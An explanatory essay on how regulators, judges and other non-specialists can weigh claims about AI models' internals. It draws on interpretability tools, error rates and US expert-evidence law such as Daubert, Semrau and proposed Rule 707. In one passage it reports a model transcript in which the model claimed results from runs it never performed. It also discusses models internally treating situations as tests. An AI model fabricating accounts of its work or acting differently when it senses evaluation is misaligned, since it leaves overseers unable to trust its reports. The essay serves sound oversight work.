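# How Non-Specialists Can Judge Claims About the Inner Workings of AI Models

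## What a mechanistic claim is and who has to judge it

A mechanistic claim is a statement about what happens inside an AI model to produce its behaviour. "The model gives uninsured patients lower urgency scores" describes only behaviour, and anyone who can run the model can check it by feeding in patient records and comparing the scores. "The model works out from the record whether a patient is insured, and lowers the score if not" is a mechanistic claim, because it describes steps between the record and the score that users don't see. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the internal workings of AI models, often make such claims. AI companies now also include them in documents that people outside the field may have to rely on.

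Many of those people are regulators, judges, hospital board members and auditors. These non-specialist overseers have authority over an AI system, and often expertise in the field where it is used, but no training in machine learning. They cannot repeat the analysis, and most could not follow it line by line, but they can ask what kind of claim they are judging and what evidence that kind of claim needs.

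Suppose a hospital wants to use an AI model that reads the notes and vital signs from the emergency desk and gives each patient an urgency score from 0 to 100. The law forbids the hospital to rank patients by their ability to pay. The developer tells the hospital regulator that the model does not use patients' insurance status, and cites an analysis of the model's internals that found no sign of it. The regulator, a former emergency physician, has to decide how much this claim should count towards approval.

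### Weights, activations and the tools for reading them

An AI model of this kind is a very large calculation. The patient's record goes in as numbers, and a stack of layers multiplies, adds and transforms them until the last layer produces the score. The weights are the numbers in the calculation, often billions of them, that stay the same for every patient. The activations are the temporary numbers that the model computes between reading a record and producing its score, so they differ with every patient.

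A training procedure, not a programmer, set the weights, adjusting them in small steps until the outputs came close to what the developer wanted. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) points out that developers design only this procedure and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. The triage developer therefore has no design document that shows whether insurance status matters.

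Testing a model's behaviour gives part of an answer, but any test set is finite. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. This is why researchers want to look inside models, which they mostly do with four tools.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. To test whether the triage model's activations reveal a patient's insurance status, they would run several thousand patient records through the model, save the activations from one layer, and label each set with the patient's status. They would then fit the probe, a simple statistical formula such as logistic regression, to predict the label from the activations, and test it on new records. If it predicts well, the activations contain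 information about who is insured, though the triage model might not use that information.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each set of activations as a combination of a few components, drawn from a dictionary of thousands, and then rebuilds the original activations from them. Researchers do not have to decide in advance which property to look for. They hope that each component stands for one recognisable thing. Researchers or another AI model look at the inputs that activate a component and give it a label such as "chest pain" or "elderly patient". The label is a guess, and Barez and colleagues warn that many components may have no causal effect on the model's output or may be illusory.

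An intervention changes or removes part of a model's calculation while it runs, so that researchers can see whether the output changes. They may set some activations to zero, add a pattern to them, or overwrite them with activations from a different input. Overwriting is called activation patching. Suppose a model scores two patient records that differ only in insurance, and gives the insured patient 70 and the uninsured patient 60. Researchers run the uninsured record again, but copy in one component's activations from the insured run. The score rises to 68, so patching that component has restored 8 of the 10 points.

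A circuit is a subset of a model's components, with the connections between them, that researchers think performs a particular task. They usually assemble it by patching many components and keeping those with large effects. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) discuss a well-known circuit in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. When a sentence describes one person giving something to another, the circuit's task is to finish it with the recipient's name rather than the giver's.

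Each of these tools can make two kinds of error. The false-positive rate is the share of cases without a property in which a method reports that the property is present. The miss rate is the share of cases with the property in which the method fails to report it. Suppose someone ran the developer's analysis on 40 triage models, 20 that use insurance status and 20 that do not. If it flagged 2 of the 20 models that ignore insurance status, its false-positive rate would be 10%. If it flagged only 12 of the 20 that use it, it would have missed 8, a miss rate of 40%. One rate can be low while the other is high. An analysis that never flagged any model would have a false-positive rate of zero and a miss rate of 100%. When a developer reports "no sign" of something, the miss rate is therefore the first one to ask about.

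### Five kinds of claim

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a ladder of evidence from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. On the lowest rung, a researcher observes that two things occur together. On the middle rung, she changes one and observes what happens to the other. On the top rung, she says what would have happened in one specific case if something inside the model had been different. Evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on a higher one. With the same caution, we can separate the statements that overseers receive into five kinds of claim.

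| Kind of claim | In the triage case | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | The activations contain enough information to tell who is insured | A probe predicts insurance status on fresh records |
| Used | The score depends on that information | Changing the information inside the model changes the score |
| Sufficient | One named component is enough to shift the score | Altering that component alone shifts the score |
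| Complete | The account covers every route from insurance status to the score | The effect disappears when researchers disable the listed parts, over a wide range of records, and rival accounts fail |
| Absent | No part of the model uses insurance status | A search with a known, low miss rate finds nothing, or a complete account leaves no room for it |

A probe can detect a property that the model doesn't use. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a probe that reads positive or negative sentiment from a model's twelfth layer with 92% accuracy. This shows that an outside classifier can extract sentiment from that layer, but not that the model's own computation depends on it. The same problem arises in the triage case. Nearly every American over 65 has Medicare, the public insurance scheme, so a probe for type of insurance may largely be detecting age, which a triage model should track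 for good medical reasons. Only an intervention can show whether the triage score depends on insurance.

Interventions also need careful interpretation. Researchers could add an "uninsured" pattern to the activations and see the score fall, which would give them a way to push the score up or down. Joshi and colleagues stress that whether the model normally uses that pattern when it scores a real record is a separate question. The pattern may mix several concepts, or adding it may change the score through a shortcut that the model does not normally take.

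Patching, as in the example of the 8 restored points, is typical evidence for a sufficiency claim, in this case that the component was enough to bring back most of the difference on these two records. It does not show that the model needs the component. If the researchers disable it in the insured patient's run and the score stays at 70, some other part of the model must have made up for the loss. Barez and colleagues mention this tendency, the "hydra effect", among the reasons why finding a mechanism does not bring reliable control over the behaviour. A developer who promises to remove a bias by deleting the component responsible may find that the bias remains.

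Completeness is harder still to establish, because it also depends on pathways that nobody has examined. An analysis can identify a real causal pathway and miss others that do the same work, and to the people doing the analysis this looks the same as having found them all. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which two peer-reviewed studies gave contradictory accounts of the mechanism behind one behaviour. A third study later found that both were partly right, and that differences in experimental method had made them impossible to compare. An overseer who had received only one of the two would have had little reason to doubt it. Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. Lin and Liu cite an experiment by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the components in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained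 on the same data, so a search of the smaller one could not have found them.

This applies to the developer's sentence about insurance, which is an absence claim. An analogy from Joshi and colleagues fits it well, although they use it to make a more general point. Nobody can tell a magnetised iron filing from an unmagnetised one by looking at them, weighing them or picking them up; it takes a magnet. Likewise, "no sign of insurance status" means that the tools the developer applied found no sign of it.

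What the developer's analysis could have missed depends on which tool staff used. If they searched the labels of a sparse autoencoder for the word "insurance", the information might be in components with labels such as "home address" or "referral from a free clinic", or spread across many components with no obvious label. Barez and colleagues allow that a model may contain concepts with no natural human description. A correctly labelled component can also fail to activate on some of the cases its label covers. Lan and colleagues list this among the known pitfalls. If staff instead trained a probe and it failed, the information might be in another layer, or in a form too complicated for a simple classifier to detect.

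Barez and colleagues list verifying that a model lacks a capability among the tasks that most need mechanistic methods. They also say that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete. Without a complete explanation, which is usually unattainable for a large model, a claim that a capability is absent has to be supported by a measurement of how often the method misses capabilities that are present.

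### How evidence for one claim comes to stand for the next

Part of the explanation is vocabulary. Verbs such as "encodes", "represents" and "mediates" sound causal, but researchers often use them for results that only show a correlation. They also write "the circuit" when they have found a circuit that can produce the behaviour, which suggests that it is the only one. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. This figure is rough, partly because an AI model did most of the annotation, under human supervision, and other models repeated it. It is also rough because researchers use many of these verbs out of habit, and an insider would read them in the weaker sense. An overseer doesn't share that habit and would naturally read them in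 the stronger sense.

The other part concerns the scores that interpretability papers report for how faithfully a circuit reproduces the model's output, or how well a label predicts when a component is active. Lin and Liu argue that such a score measures what changed when researchers intervened, but doesn't explain why the change should point to this mechanism and no other. To infer the mechanism from the score, researchers must make assumptions, for instance that patching did not activate a dormant parallel route. None of the ten papers that Lin and Liu audited had a section setting out its assumptions. Five used a validation score in place of stated assumptions, three did so in part, and the remaining two mainly criticised the methods.

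The first audit cannot show how common the practice is, because the auditors picked its ten papers by hand and only one person coded them. A follow-up on 30 papers also found no section on assumptions, but its coders worked from titles and abstracts, where few readers would expect to find one. Still, both audits establish that an overseer should not count on even prominent papers to state their assumptions, and may have to request them.

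A probe takes little time and computing power. Interventions take many experiments, and ruling out rival explanations takes many more. Probe results therefore tend to arrive first, and researchers are under considerable pressure to say something useful with them.

### Who receives mechanistic claims now

The clearest documented cases come from AI companies' safety documents. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, takes much this form, with numbered claims and supporting claims beneath them. The third claim is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely. The term means, roughly, a harmful disposition that runs through the model's conduct and that nobody has noticed. This is an absence claim, though it draws on several sorts of evidence,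 including experience with earlier models and tests of behaviour.

In an earlier document, the *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic argued that its previous models had lacked hidden, coherent and harmful goals. Most of its argument rested on how those models had behaved in use and on their limited ability to hide such goals. The company added that it was "further reassured" by a "limited amount" of interpretability work. A careful reader would give that work a small supporting role, as the company did. A summary that said "internal analysis found no hidden goals" would leave out how limited the work was.

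By September the internal evidence had grown more elaborate. A system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model at release. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, an AI investigator read transcripts of the model at work, using a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns activations into English, to help it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that one language model writes a description of an activation and another rebuilds the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward faithful descriptions, although they found that the descriptions grew more informative as training went on.

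In one transcript, the model wrote that its new game strategy had won decisively "in my runs", but it had run nothing, and the readouts described the passage as a fabrication. Anthropic sorted this and other findings into ten patterns and concluded that none of them indicated "significant misalignment concerns". Readers without technical training can understand two limits on that conclusion. Monitoring had already flagged most of the transcripts, and all the activations came from an early version of the model rather than the released version.

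An outside reader, cheema (2026), responded to a later system card, for Mythos 5.2, in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. By cheema's account, a judge scored transcripts from 1 to 10 for signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test. A score of 1 meant the state was absent from the readouts. A score of 6 or higher, which 43% of transcripts received, meant the readouts connected it to a concrete choice. Scores of 6 or higher are worded as a claim that the model used the information, but the definition requires only a judgement about the readouts' content, with no intervention. A score of 1 also describes only the readouts, not the model as a whole. cheema found the true prevalence "surprisingly unclear".

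People outside the field also read these documents. Anthropic gave the full text of its *2025 pilot risk report* to an internal review team and to METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and released a redacted version to the public. The September system card also refers to a compliance framework that covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. Officials who apply those rules have reason to read what the company reports about its models' internals, though few of them will have trained a probe.

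Bank supervision is at an earlier stage. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat (2025), an analyst at Barclays, proposed that banks use mechanistic interpretability to meet financial regulators' requirements that they be able to explain their models, but acknowledged that few firms had adopted it. A paper under the same title by Tatsat and Shater (2026) appeared in September on Risk.net, a trade publication for risk managers. Demand from supervisors is growing. In *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*, Friesen (2026) reported in July that Canadian banks and insurers had less than a year to prove to regulators how their AI makes decisions. A bank facing such a deadline has a motive to offer mechanistic claims to people trained in finance.

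Medicine may be slower to adopt interpretability findings. Lan and colleagues write that these findings remain underused in medical AI because the people who would rely on them cannot certify that they are valid.

### What expertise in the field of use can settle

The physician who regulates the triage model knows that "insurance status" could mean having any insurance, having a particular kind, or being likely to pay, and that the last of these is what matters under the law. She also knows which other entries in a record can reveal insurance status, such as the patient's address, employer, or referring clinic. If the developer looked only for a field marked "insured", she can say that it looked for the wrong property. She can also judge whether the test records resemble those from a real night in an emergency department, including unconscious patients whose insurance is unknown and transfers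 who arrive with half their notes missing.

This sort of knowledge can reveal faults that a technical reader might miss. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognised fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Anyone who knows how people photograph their catch could have predicted the problem and asked for pictures of fish in water.

Her training doesn't help her judge other questions, such as whether the model uses the information a probe detects, whether a dictionary of components is missing a third of what it should contain, or whether zeroing a component pushed the model into a state that no real patient would produce. Even a seemingly minor choice can change the result. Lan and colleagues note that measuring a model's output as probabilities, rather than as the raw scores from which the model computes them, can reverse the order in which components rank by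 importance. For these questions, she has to rely on someone else's judgement or on a test whose result she can interpret herself.

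## How courts decide which expert claims may be heard

Judges in the United States have screened expert testimony for more than a century, though few of them have scientific training. They decide whether a toxicologist, a tyre engineer or a DNA analyst may give an opinion to a jury, a role lawyers call gatekeeping. The judge decides only whether the expert's method is reliable enough for the jury to hear the opinion, not whether the expert is right. The jury may still reject an opinion that the judge allows.

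### From general acceptance to proof of reliability

The oldest test that judges still apply comes from a case about lie detection. James Frye, on trial for murder in Washington, D.C., wanted an expert to testify that his blood pressure showed he was telling the truth when he denied the killing. The trial judge refused to allow it, and the appeal court agreed in *Frye v. United States* (1923). It held that a scientific method must have gained "general acceptance" in its field before a court can admit expert testimony based on it. The party offering the evidence had to show this, but the court set no standard of proof and did not explain which scientists make up the field.

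A judge can apply the Frye test without understanding an expert's method, because she only has to find out whether scientists in the relevant field generally accept it. But a field may accept a method that nobody in it has tested well, and may take years to accept a good new one.

*Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) replaced the *Frye* test in federal courts, though some states still use *Frye*. Two families had sued the maker of Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, over their children's birth defects. More than 30 published studies had found no link in humans. The families' experts relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and unpublished re-analyses of the human data, and the lower courts excluded their testimony because these methods lacked general acceptance. The Supreme Court held that general acceptance was the wrong test. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules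 of Evidence, which governs expert testimony, a judge must find that the testimony is relevant and rests on a reliable foundation.

The Court suggested four factors for judging reliability:

- whether anyone can test the method, and whether anyone has
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate, and the standards that control how people use it
- whether it has general acceptance, now as one consideration among several

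The party offering the testimony has to show that it is more likely than not to be reliable, a standard called "preponderance of the evidence." When the case went back to the appeal court, the judges again excluded the families' experts.

*General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) dealt with the step from data to conclusion. Robert Joiner, an electrician with lung cancer, blamed PCBs, toxic chemicals found in the transformers he worked on. His experts cited, among other things, studies in which infant mice developed tumours after researchers injected them with massive doses. The Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion if there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data, and that the judge need not accept the connection on the expert's word. The party offering the opinion therefore has to justify the inference as well as the data. A developer would leave such a gap by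 showing that a probe can read insurance status and concluding that the triage model uses it. *Joiner* also held that appeal courts should overturn rulings on whether to admit expert evidence only for abuse of discretion, which leaves the decision largely to the trial judge.

*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the same burden and standard to experts who rely on technical skill or experience. A tyre had burst on a minivan and a passenger had died. An analyst checked the tyre for four signs of misuse by the owner, found fewer than two clear signs, and concluded that a defect must have caused the failure. The trial judge found nothing to support this procedure except the analyst's own confidence in it, and the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion. It added that judges may choose whichever Daubert factors suit the kind of expertise involved. The analyst reasoned much as the triage developer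 does, drawing a conclusion about something he could not observe because he had not found enough of the signs he looked for.

Rule 702 now contains most of this law. Since December 2023, its text has required the party offering expert testimony to show that, more likely than not, the expert's knowledge will help the jury, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, it is the product of reliable principles and methods, and the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. The requirement of reliable methods concerns what scientists call foundational validity, meaning evidence that a method gives repeatable and accurate results, with a measured error rate, when people use it as intended. The requirement of reliable application concerns validity as applied, meaning evidence that someone carried out a valid method properly in the particular case.

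The "more likely than not" standard was already law in 2023. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts amendments to the federal rules, explains that because the standard was missing from the text, many courts had treated the requirements as questions of weight rather than admissibility. A judge who makes this mistake notices that an expert has given no error rate, but admits the testimony and lets the jury decide how much the omission matters.

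### Reading honesty from a brain scan

The closest precedent for a claim about a model's hidden aims is a fraud case from Tennessee. Lorne Semrau, a psychologist, ran two companies that provided psychiatric care in nursing homes. Prosecutors charged him with billing for more expensive services than his psychiatrists had recorded. He said he had acted in good faith and offered the results of a brain scan to support this. The trial court excluded them, a jury convicted him on three counts, and he appealed. *United States v. Lorne Semrau* (Stranch, 2012) gives the appeal court's reasons for upholding the exclusion. It was one of the first decisions on evidence of this kind in an American criminal case.

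Steven Laken, whose company sold the test, used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. He and other researchers had scanned volunteers who had "stolen" a ring or a watch and then answered questions about it. They identified the brain regions most consistently active when the volunteers lied, then looked at those regions in new people. This is much like training a probe on an AI model's activations.

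Laken scanned Semrau twice on one day. The result was "not deceptive" for the scan about billing codes and "deceptive" for the scan about separate charges for another test. Laken thought fatigue might explain the second result, shortened the questions, and repeated that scan about two weeks later. This time the result was "not deceptive".

Several of the Daubert factors favoured Semrau. The theory was testable, and Laken and others had tested it in the laboratory and published in peer-reviewed journals. Stanford Law School's *fMRI Lie Detection Fails Its First Hearing on Reliability* recounts that the trial court also accepted Laken as a qualified expert. His qualifications did not settle whether the method worked.

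The error rates were the main difficulty. Laken reported accuracy of 86% to 97%, but conceded under cross-examination that accuracy was 71% in a later study. He also described a "huge false positive problem" in which the test labelled 60% to 70% of truthful people as liars, and in one study it correctly cleared only 6% of them. Laken's report used the 6% figure to discount the "deceptive" result, saying it was accurate only 6% of the time for a person who reports telling the truth. Peter Imrey, a statistician, testified that this was wrong, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose 100 truthful people and 100 liars take a test that flags 94 of the truthful people and all of the liars. Of the 194 people flagged, 100 are liars, or about 52%, so a flag is almost no evidence of lying, but it certainly does not show that the person is probably honest.

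The value of a "not deceptive" result depends on the miss rate. If 6 of the 100 truthful people pass and no liars do, a pass is strong evidence of honesty. If 6 liars also pass, a pass is worthless as evidence. *More on Semrau* (2012), a post on a forensic science and law blog, criticised the opinion for not making clear what each error rate applied to, but welcomed its recognition that one figure was not enough.

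Good laboratory results would not have satisfied the court, because no study had tested people accused of real crimes, who might go to prison if the examiner did not believe them, or people describing conduct from years earlier. Stranch doubted that anyone could run such a study. Laboratory researchers can check the scanner's result because they know who took the ring, but nobody could check it in Semrau's case because only he knew whether he was lying. The lack of real-world testing also counted against the method when the court considered whether it had controlling standards and whether it was generally accepted.

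Semrau's test also differed from the studies. At 63, he was older than any of their volunteers, who were between 18 and 50. None of the studies appeared to have used a third scan to settle a disagreement between the first two, and the court worried that an examiner could keep scanning until the person passed. If a liar has a 20% chance of passing any one scan, and the results are independent, the chance of passing at least once in three attempts is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. An error rate measured on single scans is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of a procedure that allows repeats. The same problem arises when a developer tries several probes and reports only the one that found nothing.

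The result was also vague. Laken admitted that it covered Semrau's answers only as a whole, and that Semrau could have lied on some of the most important questions, though Laken could not say how many. Stranch observed that general truthfulness was consistent with the jury's verdict, which convicted Semrau on only a few of the many charges. The court therefore also excluded the result under Rule 403, which lets judges keep out relevant evidence when the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs the evidence's value. It did so partly because the prosecution had not known about the test beforehand and so could not observe it or propose questions, and because Semrau risked nothing, since nobody would have heard about a failure.

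One could object that this reasoning shuts out any new method until it is no longer new. Stranch acknowledged an earlier ruling on DNA evidence, which held that novelty and uncertainty are not enough to exclude a test. *Use of Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, on the legal blog Day on Torts, quotes her as saying that scientific progress may one day tip the balance towards admission. The same kind of evidence had also failed under a different test. A month before her ruling, a Maryland judge applied Frye and excluded it from a murder trial for lack of general acceptance, according to *fMRI and Lie Detection* by the MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience.

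An AI model is easier to study than a defendant. Researchers can run it thousands of times on the same input, alter its internals, and build other models to have known aims. Laken could do none of this with Semrau. A developer who reports a measurement of a model's honesty without a realistic error rate therefore has less excuse than Laken did.

### How often judges exclude weak methods

*Semrau* shows the system working well, with an alert opponent and a careful judge, but evidence from larger numbers of cases is less encouraging. In *Psychological Assessments in Legal Contexts* (2019), Neal and colleagues reviewed 364 psychological tests that practitioners reported using in legal cases. About 90% had undergone some empirical testing, but only about 40% had generally favourable reviews in the standard reference works on test quality. The reviewers could clearly identify about 67% as generally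 accepted, but acceptance was only weakly related to quality, so a judge who relied on acceptance alone would have let in many poor tests.

In a sample of court cases involving such tests, they found that lawyers challenged the evidence in only 5.1%. About a third of those challenges succeeded, so judges excluded or limited the evidence in fewer than 2 cases in 100. Some of the unchallenged tests were presumably sound, and a lawyer may have tactical reasons not to object. But lawyers almost never challenged the tests with the weakest scientific support, which is hard to explain if the legal system reliably picks out bad methods. Judges seldom examine a method that neither side disputes. Courts also admitted several forensic methods for decades even though no one had measured their error rates.

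Meixner and Diamond took a somewhat kinder view of judges in *The Hidden Daubert Factor* (2014). They read roughly 200 rulings by federal trial courts and found that judges seldom discussed an error rate explicitly. More often, they examined faults that produce errors, such as unsuitable data or a failure to rule out other explanations. Meixner and Diamond argue that this is an implicit analysis of error. It is better than ignoring error, and someone with little statistical training can do it. The triage regulator could notice, for example, that the developer had tested its probe on records from a single hospital. But she still would not know whether the probe misses 5% of cases or 50%.

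### The dispute over Rule 707

An expert who uses an AI system to reach an opinion has to satisfy Rule 702, but a party might avoid that by offering the system's output through a technician who, in the words of the federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, merely "pressed the button". The Committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. If AI output would be expert testimony had a person given it, the party offering it would have to meet the same reliability requirements. The law firm Proskauer cites the Committee's example of an AI diagnostic report offered in a malpractice case to show that a doctor missed a diagnosis.

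Rule 702 already covers a researcher who testifies about her own probe. But the developer of the triage model might instead have an employee who only ran the software present a report in which one AI system describes the internals of another. Companies already use AI investigators for such work, as Anthropic's September system card shows.

The Committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the rule for public comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting. The comment period ran from August 2025 to February 2026. Of the 59 written comments, 3 supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

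Supporters argued that the gap exists and that people are already using it. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule because AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, told the Committee that defenders were already seeing such evidence in criminal cases. She distinguished a plain copy of a phone's contents, which may not need an expert, from an AI tool's conclusions about who was connected to whom. Andrea Roth, a law professor, warned that under current law a judge could admit such conclusions through a lay witness without any Rule 702 scrutiny.

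The Department of Justice replied that the problem had not yet arisen and that judges already had the powers they needed. A witness at a January 2026 hearing had searched the case law and found no attempt to offer generative AI's conclusions without an expert (U.S. Courts, 2026). But reported cases are a poor guide, because unchallenged evidence seldom leads to a written ruling. Owens and this witness could therefore both be right.

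Other critics objected to the drafting. The American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, feared that "machine-generated evidence" would cover location data and surveillance footage that courts routinely admit. Some commentators thought that the cost of experts would favour rich litigants. The Washington Legal Foundation, in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), supported the rule's aim but predicted that its wording would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence, because describing how AI output could be admitted without an expert might make that practice seem legitimate.

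The Committee revised the draft to answer some of these objections. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" rather than machines in general and requires advance notice to the other side. An expert would ordinarily have to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

Under the draft's explanatory note, a judge should also usually find that the proponent of a system nobody can explain has not shown it to be reliable. The proponent may overcome this if an expert describes how the developer trained the system and validation studies establish a low error rate. The Committee would therefore allow measured performance to make up for a missing explanation. The draft has no matching provision for a developer who offers an explanation without measured performance to support it,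 but the general requirement of reliable methods should apply to the explanation too, because the method used to produce an account of the triage model's internals can be wrong.

On 7 May 2026 the Committee decided not to put the revised rule forward for now. Its parent body, the Standing Committee, met in early June and also took no action on it. Rule 707 is not on the U.S. Courts list of evidence rules that the Standing Committee released for comment this year. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

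The Advisory Committee planned to hear first from AI specialists and lawyers who handle such evidence, at a mini-conference during its autumn meeting. U.S. Courts' *Meetings and Hearings of the Rules Committees* lists it for 15 October 2026 in Boston. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* urged participants to discuss whether anyone can properly test AI evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. The minutes of the Committee's last two meetings each came out with the papers for the Standing Committee session that followed, so a record of the Boston discussion may appear before the Standing Committee meets on 5 January 2027.

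Ontario may have rules sooner. Wilbur (2026) reported in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that a committee there was drafting them and expected to have a text in November.

### What an AI regulator could copy

The burden of proof is the easiest part of the courts' approach to borrow. The developer has to show the triage regulator that its analysis is reliable, rather than the regulator having to show that it isn't. The developer has not met that burden if nobody has measured how often the analysis misses a model that uses insurance status. Without this rule, a regulator who cannot find the flaw in a technical argument may feel obliged to accept it.

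The regulator could also hold a separate hearing on the method before considering its results. In *Semrau*, a magistrate judge, without a jury present, heard evidence about the studies, the error rates and how the scans were conducted. The regulator could ask the developer to explain what its analysis can detect, how often it fails and how many versions staff tried before presenting the result. The draft note to Rule 707 suggests further topics, including what records the system keeps and whether evaluators independent of the developer have had access to it.

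The regulator's decision would be easier to check if she gave written reasons. The magistrate judge in *Semrau* went through the Daubert factors one at a time, so the appeal court could see which findings favoured the evidence and which did not. A similar record would help the next hospital that wants to buy the model, and other regulators who receive the same kind of analysis.

Judges depend on an opponent to find the problems, and this part of the court system does not transfer so easily. Under cross-examination, Laken conceded the 71% figure and the absence of any research on real crimes, and Imrey's testimony gave the court its grounds for rejecting Laken's error rates. A developer who applies for approval usually faces nobody with the same motive to look for faults. Neal and colleagues found that challenges are rare even when there is an opponent, so a regulator who relies on others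 to object may hear few objections.

Gatekeeping also relies on one person screening the evidence and others weighing it. The regulator does both, and once she has read "no sign of insurance status" she cannot easily disregard it. She could have a colleague finish reviewing the method before she sees the findings.

She also doesn't have to adopt the courts' standard of proof, "more likely than not." That standard makes sense in a civil dispute, where a mistake in either direction does roughly equal harm. But if a mistaken claim would leave uninsured patients waiting longer for emergency care, she has good reason to demand stronger evidence of reliability.

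The regulator also has more options than a judge, who generally has to admit or exclude testimony about past events. She can approve the model for one hospital, require checks on its scores, and re-examine the claim when the developer changes the model. She will need to re-examine it because a new version may process insurance status differently, and an analysis of the old one would not show that.

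## What judges, lawyers and jurors notice and miss in scientific evidence

The Daubert factors are only useful to a judge who can tell a well-designed study from a badly designed one. Since the 1990s psychologists have tested whether judges can do this, and whether lawyers and jurors make up for it when judges can't. The researchers usually write several versions of one expert's research, identical except that some contain a flaw, and give each participant one version. If people rate the flawed version as highly as the sound one, they either missed the flaw or didn't see why it matters.

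### What judges know about scientific method

Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001), in *Asking the gatekeepers*, surveyed 400 American state court judges, chosen at random to represent state judges nationally. They asked the judges what the Daubert factors meant and how they would apply them. Only 5% clearly understood falsifiability, and only 4% clearly understood error rate. A claim is falsifiable if some possible result would show that it is wrong. The triage developer's claim would fail this test if staff were ready to explain away any component that responded to insurance status as responding to something else.

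The judges did better on the two factors that concern other people's opinion of the research. *Evaluating the Influence of Daubert's Cross-Examination Safeguard on Attorneys' and Jurors' Judgments* (Austin, 2013), a dissertation that reviews this field, reports that 71% understood peer review and 81% understood general acceptance. Judges gave general acceptance the most weight. About 91% approved of their role as gatekeepers, but only 52% thought their education had prepared them for it. Few asked the interviewer to explain a term, so many judges probably didn't realize they had misunderstood one.

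Law school may be part of the reason. Austin cites a study in which law students became no better at reasoning about statistics and research methods during their training, while psychology graduate students improved.

Still, explaining a concept to an interviewer is harder than recognising a problem on paper. A judge who can't define "error rate" might object when an expert's method keeps giving wrong answers. To test this, researchers had to show judges flawed studies.

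### Three common flaws

Most of the experiments used the three flaws in this table. None involved AI models, so the last column gives analogies, not findings.

| Flaw | Plain example | Counterpart in an interpretability study |
|---|---|---|
| Missing control group | A company gives 100 people a cold remedy and 90 recover within a week. Nobody knows how many would have recovered without it. | Staff report that a tool found meaningful components in the triage model, but they never ran a randomised control, the same analysis on a copy with random numbers in place of the learned weights. The tool might have found equally convincing components there. |
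| Confound | A school uses a new textbook in morning classes and the old one in the afternoon. If the morning pupils do better, the cause could be the book or the time of day. | The records of insured patients come from one hospital and those of uninsured patients from another. A probe that separates them may be detecting how each hospital writes its notes. |
| Experimenter bias | A wine taster who knows which glass holds the expensive wine gives it a higher score. | A researcher who hopes to find no sign of insurance status examines a component that responds to "self-pay" and "free clinic", and labels it "type of referral". |

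### Judges and lawyers

In *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations*, Kovera and McAuliff (2000) gave Florida judges a short account of a workplace sexual harassment lawsuit. The plaintiff wanted to call a psychologist who had studied how sexually suggestive material affects men's behaviour towards women. Versions of the account differed in whether her study was sound or had one of three flaws, and in whether she had published it in a peer-reviewed journal.

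Overall, 17% of the judges would have admitted the testimony, and neither the study's flaws nor its publication made a reliable difference. The admission rate was 17% for the sound study, 11% for the version without a control group, 17% for the one with a confound and 24% for the one with possible experimenter bias. At these rates, a judge would admit about 17 of 100 sound studies and about 17 of 100 flawed ones. She would be strict, but her rulings would not separate sound studies from flawed ones. Similarly, a regulator who rejects most mechanistic claims is not necessarily screening them well.

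Austin reports that when explaining why they rejected the testimony, only 8% of judges mentioned the missing control group, 13% the confound and 9% the experimenter bias.

Judges with scientific training rated the sound study more favourably than untrained judges did, and the confounded study less favourably. Training made no difference to ratings of the other two flawed studies. This is puzzling, because one of those two lacked a control group, the flaw that jurors in later experiments noticed most easily. An overseer who asks a colleague with a science degree to check a developer's report should not assume that the colleague will catch every kind of problem.

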